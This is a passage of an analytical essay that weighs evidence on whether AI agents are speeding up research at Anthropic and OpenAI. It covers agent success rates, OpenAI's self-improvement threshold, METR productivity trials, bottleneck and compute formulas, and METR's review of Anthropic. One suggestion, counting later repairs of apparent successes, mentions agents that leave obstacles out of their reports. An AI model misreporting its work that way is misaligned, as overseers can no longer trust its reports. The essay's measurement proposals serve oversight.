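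Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement more directly by comparing the next step a model would take in a research session with the one the researcher chose. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, according to gentic.news. This is a remarkable result if it holds for research in general, but choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project, since the researcher has already defined the goal and discarded most of the alternatives.

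### Fifteen minutes

Naam, who argued in September that AI progress had not sped up, read the chart of success rates in OpenAI's first report as showing that the length of task agents complete successfully 80% of the time had stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. But OpenAI said that success rates had generally increased at several levels of difficulty over the same period.

The November figures allow a rough test of his reading. Two points are enough to fit the curve METR uses for its time horizons, and OpenAI gives success rates for two groups of tasks. The following estimates place each group at the geometric midpoint of its range of task lengths, about 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter tasks and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer ones.

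| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The March estimate of 13 minutes is very close to Naam's figure, although it comes from different data. The October estimate is hardly any higher, yet the task length at 50% success grew to 2.6 times its earlier value, doubling about every five months. Both can happen because success now falls off more slowly as tasks get longer. Agents improved a great deal at long tasks that they used to fail almost every time, but on this estimate their reliability on short tasks improved much less.

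Naam may therefore have been right about the 80% line but wrong to conclude from it that little had changed. A company needs a success rate of 80% or more to leave agents unsupervised. But a researcher who can quickly tell whether a result is good gains a lot when the success rate on half-day tasks rises from 13% to 35%, because the agent then needs about three attempts on average instead of nearly eight.

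The estimate at 80% is uncertain, however, because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, for which the November figures above include no data. If the curve had kept its March shape, the 80% length calculated from the October figures would be about 40 minutes, a clear improvement. The periods also differ, since Naam's data ended in July, before GPT-6 Astra came out. His chart also seems to include tasks in which people stepped in, while the November rates cover only unaided work by agents. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing unaided success rates for tasks of 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes for every month of the year.

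### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

Companies also use their own figures to decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its set of rules for dangerous capabilities, tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open up entirely new routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with a High capability.

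Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The higher Critical threshold requires either an AI researcher of superhuman ability or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Only Critical includes a measured speed-up, so a company could reach High without knowing whether its research had become any faster.

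In July, none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In November, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra did, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model with this rating that it has released outside the company, so GPT-6 Astra can't have had the rating when it came out in September. He gives OpenAI credit for admitting that the model reached High rather than dodging the question. A High rating obliges the company to add safeguards, but telling customers that a model is as useful as an experienced engineer doesn't hurt sales.

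OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations behind the High rating from other assessments that it includes for information. Part of the case for the rating was that 27 of 28 employees surveyed favoured the model. If the employees had been indifferent, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided in the model's favour about once in nine million surveys.

But a preference doesn't show how much better people find the option they choose. Nearly everyone would prefer an assistant that saved them ten minutes a day, about 2% of a working day, to one that saved them nothing. The survey result would look the same if the assistant doubled their output. It is good evidence that researchers find GPT-6.2 Astra useful, which is what High is mostly about, but it can't show how much faster OpenAI now develops its models.

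The framework compares the agent with a mid-career engineer on impact, not reliability. The agent finished only 35% of half-day tasks without help, and an engineer with that success rate would be unlikely to keep the job. Whether an agent that fails about two times in three can match a good engineer's impact depends mainly on how long people take to check its work. OpenAI could measure that time directly.

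### What the companies could publish

Readers can't yet compare even the companies' simplest figures. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, which equals 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays a day. To match OpenAI's October ratio of agent-workdays to researchers, Anthropic would need nearly 16,000 researchers, and it almost certainly has far fewer. Its staff may use agents much more heavily than OpenAI's, or it may be counting idle agents. Success rates are also hard to compare. gentic.news reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest open-ended tasks in May, about twice OpenAI's October rate for tasks of four to eight hours, but the two categories may cover completely different work.

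A common format wouldn't be difficult, because both companies already use Epoch AI's classifications. Anthropic uses Epoch's scale of automation, and OpenAI uses Epoch's list of six research phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Each company could publish a table with the phases as rows and the levels of automation as columns, giving both the hours of human work and the percentages in each cell. If AI led more tasks merely because people had added 30 quick analyses, readers would see that the hours of human work had stayed the same.

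Testing models on a fixed set of tasks would prevent changes in what researchers delegate from affecting the comparison between models. A company could set aside several hundred real research tasks from one month, save their files and starting conditions, and have every new model attempt them. It would have to keep the tasks out of the models' training data.

People who don't know which model did the work should also check a random sample of the AI ratings. In a sample of 400 tasks, the success rate would usually be within about five percentage points of the true rate. The company could publish how often these reviewers disagreed with the classifier, how many outcomes were uncertain, and how many apparent successes had to be repaired within the next month. Counting these repairs would identify agents that leave obstacles out of their reports.

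None of these figures would reveal a training method. OpenAI argues that AI laboratories "should be required to track and publicly report indicators" of recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has called on other companies to publish measurements like its own. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could draw the random sample themselves, so the company could not choose its best month or its easiest tasks.

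## Does faster work by researchers make research faster?

People can misjudge how much time AI saves them, even in work they know well. The best-known evidence is a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, when AI tools were much weaker than they are now. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

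The tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

Because the programmers defined each task before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into three. However, they reported their own working times, and only 44% had used Cursor before. The projects were also large and mature, with strict standards, so people who knew the code so well probably had little to learn from a model. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, found the opposite effect in a trial inside Google with tools from the summer of 2024. They gave 96 engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by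 about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding from their result that AI is useless elsewhere or that later models won't help.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, so either result could be due to chance.

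METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, which are the tasks on which AI helps most.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and two take one hour each. If the developer submits only the eight slower tasks to the trial, it will find a saving of 10%, although the saving across all ten is 26%.

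METR cut developers' pay for taking part from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to give up AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without it. Tasks also became hard to time, because developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much.

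This bias grows as the tools improve, because the people who gain most from them have the strongest reason to stay out of the trial. A small effect in a trial like this therefore can't rule out a large effect at a company where everyone works with AI.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees have reported much larger gains, and their estimates have risen quickly. The company's figures for Opus 4.5, which wunan highlighted on the discussion site LessWrong, came from its heaviest users. Todd gives the estimates for the next two models in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The last two rows of the table come from informal polls that The Indian Express described.

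| Model | Staff's estimate of their own productivity, compared with working without AI |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | median 2 times, mean over 3 times |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | median 2 times |
| Mythos (spring 2026) | geometric mean 4 times |
| Mythos 5 (mid-2026) | about 6 times |
| Most capable internal model (October 2026) | about 12 times |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic asked different groups and averaged their answers in different ways. For example, a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot but barely change a median.

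Taken literally, a 12-fold gain means that an employee can do what used to be eight hours of work, including meetings and reading, in 40 minutes. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. Someone who clicks on a number in the messaging program Slack is unlikely to work out how the week would have gone without AI, and that would be hard anyway after months of always using it. An engineer who writes code much faster may also leave colleagues with more of it to review.

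People may also count work that they would never have done by hand when they estimate their speedup. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. An analyst who produces 20 charts in the time that two used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but if three of them are useful, the work is worth perhaps one and a half times as much.

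The Anthropic polls are still some evidence that AI speeds up the staff's work. In METR's first trial, the programmers felt 1.25 times as fast as without AI but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated theirs by the same factor, a reported gain of 12 times would mean a true gain of about 8 times. Nobody knows whether the error stays the same as the tools improve, but staff would have to overstate their speed by a factor of 12 for there to be no real gain.

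Such surveys have also influenced safety decisions. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had nearly reached the maximum score on most of its autonomy tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore judged the models' research ability mainly by surveying 16 employees. METR pointed out that it is difficult to get accurate estimates this way. Greenblatt, who had expected only a small acceleration in 2026, wants outside organisations to conduct the surveys. They could at least ask every team the same questions each time and publish all the answers.

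### From activity to finished software

Even an accurate measure of individual speed would leave out what happens to the work afterwards. Two studies from 2026 follow programmers' work into these later stages. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other people usually review before the team accepts it.

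Developers who submit twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes) have not necessarily made twice as much progress. Becker and colleagues criticise earlier research for using this count as a measure, because developers can divide the same work into smaller pull requests. The count also leaves out the reviewers' time.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang compare coding activity with releases, the versions of a program that developers make available to users. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. With 2.8 times the activity and 1.3 times the releases, each release involved more than twice as much activity as before. The gap was presumably smaller in other cases, since 180% is an upper figure. The extra work may have made the releases better, but it may also have gone into code that nobody needed, or waited for people to review and test it.

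These studies apply only partly to AI laboratories. Laboratories get the strongest models first and spend far more on running them than most software teams can. They can also tolerate faults that would be unacceptable in customer software. *My picture of the present in AI* argues that unreliable code is rarely catastrophic in AI research, because researchers usually run experiments in fairly small, self-contained projects. A crashed experiment sets researchers back a few hours, which is less serious than the loss of customers a bank may suffer when its software crashes.

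On the other hand, while an ordinary software team can release a feature as soon as it works, a laboratory must first find out whether a change makes a model better, which can take weeks of training, and whether the improvement survives in a larger model. Even less of a speed-up in activity could therefore carry through to research results than to software releases. The essay also estimates that the engineering speed-up is larger at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and much smaller at Google DeepMind, so a single figure for "AI laboratories" would hide large differences.

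### The bottleneck arithmetic

As a formula, Amdahl's law, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, is:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. For example, if half the work becomes 10 times faster, the whole job takes 55% of its original time, making it about 1.8 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share becomes | The whole becomes |
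|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times faster | 1.8 times faster |
| 50% | instantaneous | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 12 times faster | 3.75 times faster |
| 80% | instantaneous | 5 times faster |
| 95% | 12 times faster | 7.7 times faster |

An employee who says AI makes them "12 times" faster may be thinking only of the part of the job that AI does well. If that part normally takes 80% of their time, the whole job gets less than four times faster. To make the whole job 12 times faster, AI would have to speed up at least 92% of it, even if it did that part instantly.

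Anthropic makes a similar correction in its own economic forecasts. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company had estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. It reduced this estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 after also allowing for bottlenecks. The forecast uses data from November 2025 and covers ordinary jobs, so the exact reduction is weak evidence about research in late 2026.

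The formula already assumes that researchers put the time they save into the slow part of their work. In the first row of the table, a researcher who used to write code for four hours of an eight-hour day now does so for about 45 minutes and spends more than seven hours on everything else. If the slow part is a two-week training run, the formula overestimates the speedup, because researchers can't shorten the run by spending more time on it.

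A better reply is that people can reorganise their work to do less of the slow part. Instead of debating which of five designs to build, researchers can now have agents build all five. An engineering team that can't keep up with code review can have a model check routine changes, so that engineers read only those that could ruin a training run.

Kwa (2026) finds some support for this reply in Anthropic's code statistics. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every hour of other work required a fixed amount of code. Then even instantaneous coding could only double code output, because the researcher would have twice as much time for other work. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, so they must be using much more code for each hour of other work, unless the extra code is wasted.

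His conclusion that coding agents more than double a researcher's output held in every model he tried. But it assumes that each line of code is as useful as before and no wordier, which is doubtful when an agent writes most of the code. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and only Claude has checked his mathematics.

A reader who replied to Kwa described how a company could use the extra code to test many more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. Suppose a team used to test ten ideas a month, and one of them worked. Agents now let it test 40. If the other 30 are just as promising, the team finds four good ideas a month. But it presumably tested its best ideas first. If only one in 50 of the others works, it finds 1.6 a month on average, so four times as many experiments produce 1.6 times as many improvements. The gain therefore depends on how good the rejected ideas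 were, and few teams have had reason to find that out.

### When the chips are busy

Every additional experiment also needs chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why research labour and computing power limit each other: researchers without chips can't find out which ideas work, and chips without researchers have nothing worth running. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

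software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Software progress means better methods, which produce a more capable model from the same amount of training. Labour includes the work of people and AI, and computing power means the chips researchers use for experiments. Each exponent is less than 1, so doubling one input alone gives less than twice the progress.

| Labour | Computing power for research | Software progress |
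|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | unchanged | 2.1 times as fast |
| 12 times as much | unchanged | 3.9 times as fast |
| unchanged | 4 times as much | 1.9 times as fast |
| 4 times as much | 4 times as much | 4 times as fast |

Even if Anthropic's staff did work 12 times as fast, the formula would imply that the company's methods improved only about four times as fast, unless it also added chips.

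Greenblatt's own estimates for AI progress as a whole are lower still. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guesses that AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast if everyone worked four times as fast, and that everyone would have to work about five times as fast to double it. The difference from the table makes sense if better methods account for only part of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. For example, if methods accounted for two thirds of progress, the formula would give an overall speedup of about 1.8 times when everyone works four times as fast.

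Other forecasters are more pessimistic about what labour alone can do. As Greenblatt understands it, the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires a speed-up of around eight times for the same doubling. He suspects that Anthropic uses a different model for its decisions, and wants the company to publish it or let outsiders review it.

OpenAI's survey gives a rough check on the exponents. The median researcher there would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to keep coding agents. If both losses would slow the team equally, the exponents in a formula of this kind must be about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for computing power. OpenAI's researchers therefore seem to put more weight on computing power than Greenblatt does. With those exponents, agents valued at 40% of the team's headcount would make each person 1.7 times as productive but research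 only about 1.2 times as fast.

The formula also assumes that labour can always make up for missing chips. If half the chips disappeared, about 1.8 times as much labour would restore the old pace. With a thousand times as much labour and no new chips, progress would be 45 times as fast, which is hard to believe, since all the new ideas would have to be tested on the same chips. At the other extreme, if every chip were already running the best experiment anyone could think of, extra labour would add nothing. Laboratories are somewhere in between, and small changes in staff or chips can't show where extra labour stops helping.

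METR tentatively found no bottleneck in sight at Anthropic, including in computing power for experiments, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis from the public report. Tadepalli points out that companies don't keep the number of chips fixed anyway. When researchers become faster, each additional chip becomes more useful to them, so the company has a strong reason to buy more. Research then speeds up partly because of AI and partly because of the new chips.

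AI can also get more out of the chips a company already has. Agents can rewrite an experiment to run faster, find a fault before the run begins, or stop a run that is clearly failing. They may also choose better experiments. If Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 in TasteVal applied to all of a laboratory's experiments, it would be like having 2.3 times as many chips, and by Greenblatt's formula software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. At the lower end of TasteVal's confidence interval, the gain would be only about 6%. TasteVal's tasks were also small and had reliable scores, so the gain in ordinary research could be lower.

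### A trial inside a laboratory

A large AI company could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning models to its research teams. For example, 20 teams could use the newest internal model for six months while another 20 use one that is a year old. Nobody would have to work without AI, which should avoid many of the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. The company would learn how much a year's improvement in models speeds up research, and it could repeat the trial with each generation.

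Within each group, half the teams would get twice as many chips. If the newest model helped only the teams with extra chips, a shortage of chips would be holding the other teams back. If it helped teams with and without extra chips equally, chips would not yet be the main limit.

At the end of the trial, a separate group that didn't know which model each team had used would train a medium-sized model with and without the team's proposed changes. The trial should measure how much less computing power the changed version needs to reach the same level of ability, rather than how much code the team wrote or how many experiments it ran. The company would then report which changes it kept in its next large model.

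Luck would matter a lot, because a single idea can be worth more than a year of routine work. If individual teams' results typically differed from the average by 50%, the averages of two groups of 20 teams would typically differ by about 16% through chance alone. The trial could then easily detect a doubling but would probably miss a gain of 10%. The teams would also need separate copies of shared software. Otherwise, a tool that one group built with the newest model would also help the other group, which would shrink the difference between them.

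Companies have strong reasons to refuse such a trial. If the newest model doubled a team's output, giving 20 of the 40 teams the old one would reduce total output over the six months by a quarter, compared with giving every team the new one. Companies would lose almost nothing if the model made no difference, so those that believe most firmly in their models expect to lose the most from the trial.

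The results could also help competitors. ETV Bharat reported that McCandlish said the causes of Anthropic's speed-up are commercially sensitive. A company could publish the size of the effect without describing any method. But a small effect would embarrass a company that sells its models as research assistants, and a large one could require it to add safeguards under its own safety policy.

A shorter version would hardly slow anyone down. A company with a new internal model could draw lots to decide which teams get it first, then give it to the rest six weeks later. Six weeks is too short for most ideas to reach a large model, but it is long enough to count how many experiments the teams finish and how many of the results others can reproduce.

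## Has AI progress sped up, and did AI cause it?

Until a company publishes such a trial, the best evidence is whether better models now arrive sooner. To check this, researchers need a measure of ability that can compare models released several years apart. They also need a way to separate AI's contribution from other changes over the same period.

### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark lasts long enough for this, because models eventually saturate it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

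expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. C and D are unknown beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the published scores.

Suppose a is 1 for two tests. On the easier test, model A scores 50% and model B scores 73%, which puts B one unit above A. On the harder test, B scores 50% and model C scores 73%, so C is one unit above B. C is therefore two units above A, even though A and C have never taken the same test.

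C would score 88% on the easier test. Someone who watched only that test would see a gain of 23 points from A to B, then 15 from B to C, and might conclude that progress was slowing, although both steps are the same size on the index. The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so it makes sense to compare rates of growth but not to call a model with 150 points 20% better than one with 125.

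Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's internal figure is similar, at 16.4 points a year. Progress in the best public models therefore sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and has stayed close to that pace.

### Why the slope depends on the analyst

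A claim that progress has doubled compares two slopes, and the result can change a good deal with the start date. These scores are invented:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 100 | 115 | 120 | 135 | 155 |

The score rose by 20 points in the last year. That is 1.7 times the average rate from year 0 to year 3, twice the rate from year 1 to year 3, and 1.3 times the rate from year 2 to year 3. All three are correct, but the second makes the change look largest because it starts just before a slow year.

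Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on which models are compared. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, and calculated that its best models had improved by about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that trend, about five months ahead of schedule. Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error, so someone who tracked only the Opus models would have seen no acceleration that spring.

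Release dates can also distort the slope. Suppose a company finishes two models six months apart, and the second scores 12 points higher, a rate of 24 points a year. If the company releases the first model one month after finishing it and the second three months after, the releases are eight months apart, and outsiders calculate a rate of 18 points a year.

### What METR examined at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic avoided this last problem by dating each model from when it became available to most employees, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). This also let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. The unreleased models include one from 2022 and three recent ones, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the report.

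METR's staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the list of what they could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used for training, the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers, spending on agents, and records that credited progress to particular employees. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

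The main result is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also drew on non-public evidence and judged overall that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace wouldn't have surprised it. Most, but not all, of the team agreed.

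The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or, more importantly, from the assumption about how hard the test tasks are relative to each other. Suppose two models score 60% and 80% on a new benchmark. That gap could reflect a small gain in ability if the tasks are about equally hard, but a much larger one if their difficulty varies widely. Estimates for the newest models depend most on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so changing this assumption can stretch or shrink the recent part of the curve while leaving the earlier part almost unchanged.

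METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The direction of the change is therefore much better established than its size.

### A jump or a faster pace

Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, so Anthropic might have made one big jump and then continued at its old pace. The apparent speedup from a single jump shrinks when measured over a longer period, while a lasting speedup would stay the same size. For example, if a company normally gains 15 points a year and also makes one jump of 6 points, it gains 21 points in the first year, or 1.4 times the usual amount, but 36 points over two years, which is only 1.2 times the usual amount.

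METR's newer data points suggest a lasting change, but they may provide less evidence than their number implies. The forum user dprkay notes in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and infers that they are variants of those models. They score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public models, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's current rate of 29 points a year. If dprkay is right, they show that Anthropic had something slightly better than it released, but they add little independent evidence about the trend.

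dprkay had Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different sets of models, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. This agrees with METR that the pace changed, but makes the lasting part of the change smaller. A few more models would help to separate the two descriptions, because the jump would matter less and less.

### How METR arrived at 80%

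METR did not expect a large acceleration. According to its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, a laboratory faces diminishing returns and depends on adding computing power, so it would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input to go much faster overall.

Data on training showed that computing power had not started to grow faster. That left changes in how Anthropic did its research, and the largest obvious one was that its staff had begun to use AI for most of their work. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they tried far more.

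Another employee, however, said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR weighed the competing explanations and settled on about 80%, which it calls a subjective estimate. The 1.9 comes from lines fitted to scores, so anyone with the scores could repeat the calculation, but another careful reviewer might weigh the same interviews differently and arrive at a figure other than 80%.

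METR also thinks AI's share grew during the year. An estimate from May supports this. Todd judged that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos. In an internal survey of 18 researchers, only one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. A model can save researchers a lot of time without being able to replace any of them, but the survey makes it harder to believe that AI was already doing most of the work that led to Mythos.

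### The attribution arithmetic

A pace 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it contributes 0.72, and other causes contribute 0.18. Without AI's additional help, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times the old pace, so that help multiplies the pace by about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

This assumes that the contributions add up. If they multiply instead, and 80% refers to AI's share on a logarithmic scale, AI's multiplier is 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67, and the other causes together contribute a factor of 1.14. The two methods give similar answers here, but a share is harder to define when one cause makes another more effective.

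Suppose hiring alone would have raised the pace to 1.3 times its earlier level, AI alone would have raised it to 1.46 times, and the two together raise it to 1.9 times because every new employee also has AI. Of the 0.9 increase, hiring alone accounts for 0.3 and AI alone for 0.46. The remaining 0.14 comes from having both. AI's share of the increase is 51% if none of that 0.14 is credited to AI and 67% if all of it is, so two people who agree about everything that happened at Anthropic could still report shares 16 points apart.

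AI's multiplier also depends heavily on the two uncertain inputs. The table uses the additive method and METR's wider range for the overall pace.

| Overall pace, compared with before | AI's multiplier if it caused 50% of the increase | AI's multiplier if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 times | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The calculation also combines figures for different periods. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80% describes October 2026. If AI's share was lower at first, its average multiplier over the year was below 1.6. On the other hand, Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025, so the figure measures only what AI has added since then.

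A 1.6-fold speedup in AI progress is plausible given what is known about individual productivity. Greenblatt's estimate of how individual speed affects AI progress implies that people would have to work a little over three times as fast, well below the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in polls.

Chips are the main rival explanation that can be quantified. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli argues that computing power for research explains much of the acceleration. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers and their agents would have to do 3.2 times as much work to make methods improve 1.9 times as fast without extra chips. If the company also had twice as many chips for experiments as its usual growth would have provided, 1.8 times as much work would be enough. The chips would then explain nearly half of the acceleration on a logarithmic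 scale. METR's figure of 80% is hard to reconcile with an effect that large, but its analysis of computing power for experiments isn't public.

### The 2024 speed-up, a year later

Another explanation is that Anthropic merely repeated what OpenAI had done a year earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread by the commentator nostalgebraist, made this argument after METR published its review. The best score in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, but a breakdown by company shows that the acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their scores also began to rise about twice as fast. This change is visible even in the ordinary ECI, without unreleased models.

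Each company doubled its pace once. The industry frontier did not speed up twice, so it isn't moving four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with the speedup in 2024, because they weren't good enough yet. The usual explanation was reinforcement learning for reasoning, a form of training in which a model works through problems at length and learns from its successful attempts. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's change should need a different explanation, when Anthropic could have started using the same method on a large scale later.

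This is the strongest published objection to the 80% estimate. It also undermines Rodriguez's argument that a research breakthrough could have started Anthropic's acceleration but not sustained it. OpenAI's slope doubled and stayed there for about two years, apparently because of one new training method. Evidently, a breakthrough can sustain faster progress for a long time if it leads to a new series of improvements.

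OpenAI's recent record is some evidence against the opposing view. Its researchers use agents heavily, and that use multiplied during 2026. If agents were enough to double a laboratory's pace, OpenAI's scores should have sped up a second time. Yet its internal rate of 16.4 points a year is only about 10% to 20% above the public trend since 2024. Perhaps agents increased OpenAI's pace just as its earlier method was running out of easy gains, so the two effects partly canceled. The scores are consistent with that explanation but provide no specific evidence for it.

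nostalgebraist's explanation has difficulties of its own. Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode in February 2025, more than half a year before its trend changed. The explanation therefore has to rely on the scale or quality of the training, not on the date when Anthropic adopted the method. If the scale had grown because Anthropic devoted much more computing power to it, METR should have noticed, since it had figures for training compute in each area. Better training at the same cost would be harder to rule out.

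METR does not deny that something like this happened. It gives other causes a large role in late 2025, so the disagreement is about 2026. METR thinks AI then became the main cause, while on nostalgebraist's account the original cause may have continued. METR had data on the efficiency of Anthropic's reinforcement learning that could probably help decide between these explanations, but the public version doesn't include it.

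### An index of checkable work

AECI may overstate how much the models have improved overall, because it consists of tasks whose results are easy to check. METR also gives reasons its estimate may be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that AECI has sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice.

Evidence from ordinary use could help, but Anthropic has published little that is suitable. Naam found that agents' reliability on real research tasks at OpenAI improved much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. Anthropic hadn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so he used hardly any of its data. His result therefore raises doubts about benchmarks in general but doesn't show that Anthropic's real progress fell short of its benchmark scores.

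Revenue is a rough measure of whether customers find the models more useful. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, probably faster than any company of its size had ever grown. This is good evidence that the models are useful, because customers wouldn't pay so much more for models that had improved only on tests. But it is poor evidence that research has sped up, because a model whose ability improves at a steady rate can still become much more valuable when it crosses a threshold of usefulness, such as finishing a programming task without constant help.

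The comparison period is another weak point. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. nostalgebraist's comparison may explain why, since OpenAI had already sped up for much of that time and Anthropic hadn't. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than in the comparison period, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. If AI still caused 80% of the increase, its multiplier by the additive method would then be about 1.4.

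Nobody has yet found the same acceleration at another company, and METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it covers all developers. In November, METR introduced its own index, which Kinniment and colleagues used for public models. Outsiders can use it without relying on a company's scores, but they can't use it to track unreleased models.

METR acknowledges that the redactions make readers rely on its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish, who defended the redactions, promised that Anthropic would provide an analysis of its own pace in the following weeks. That analysis could add useful figures, but it would come from the company that decided what to remove from METR's report.

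### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?
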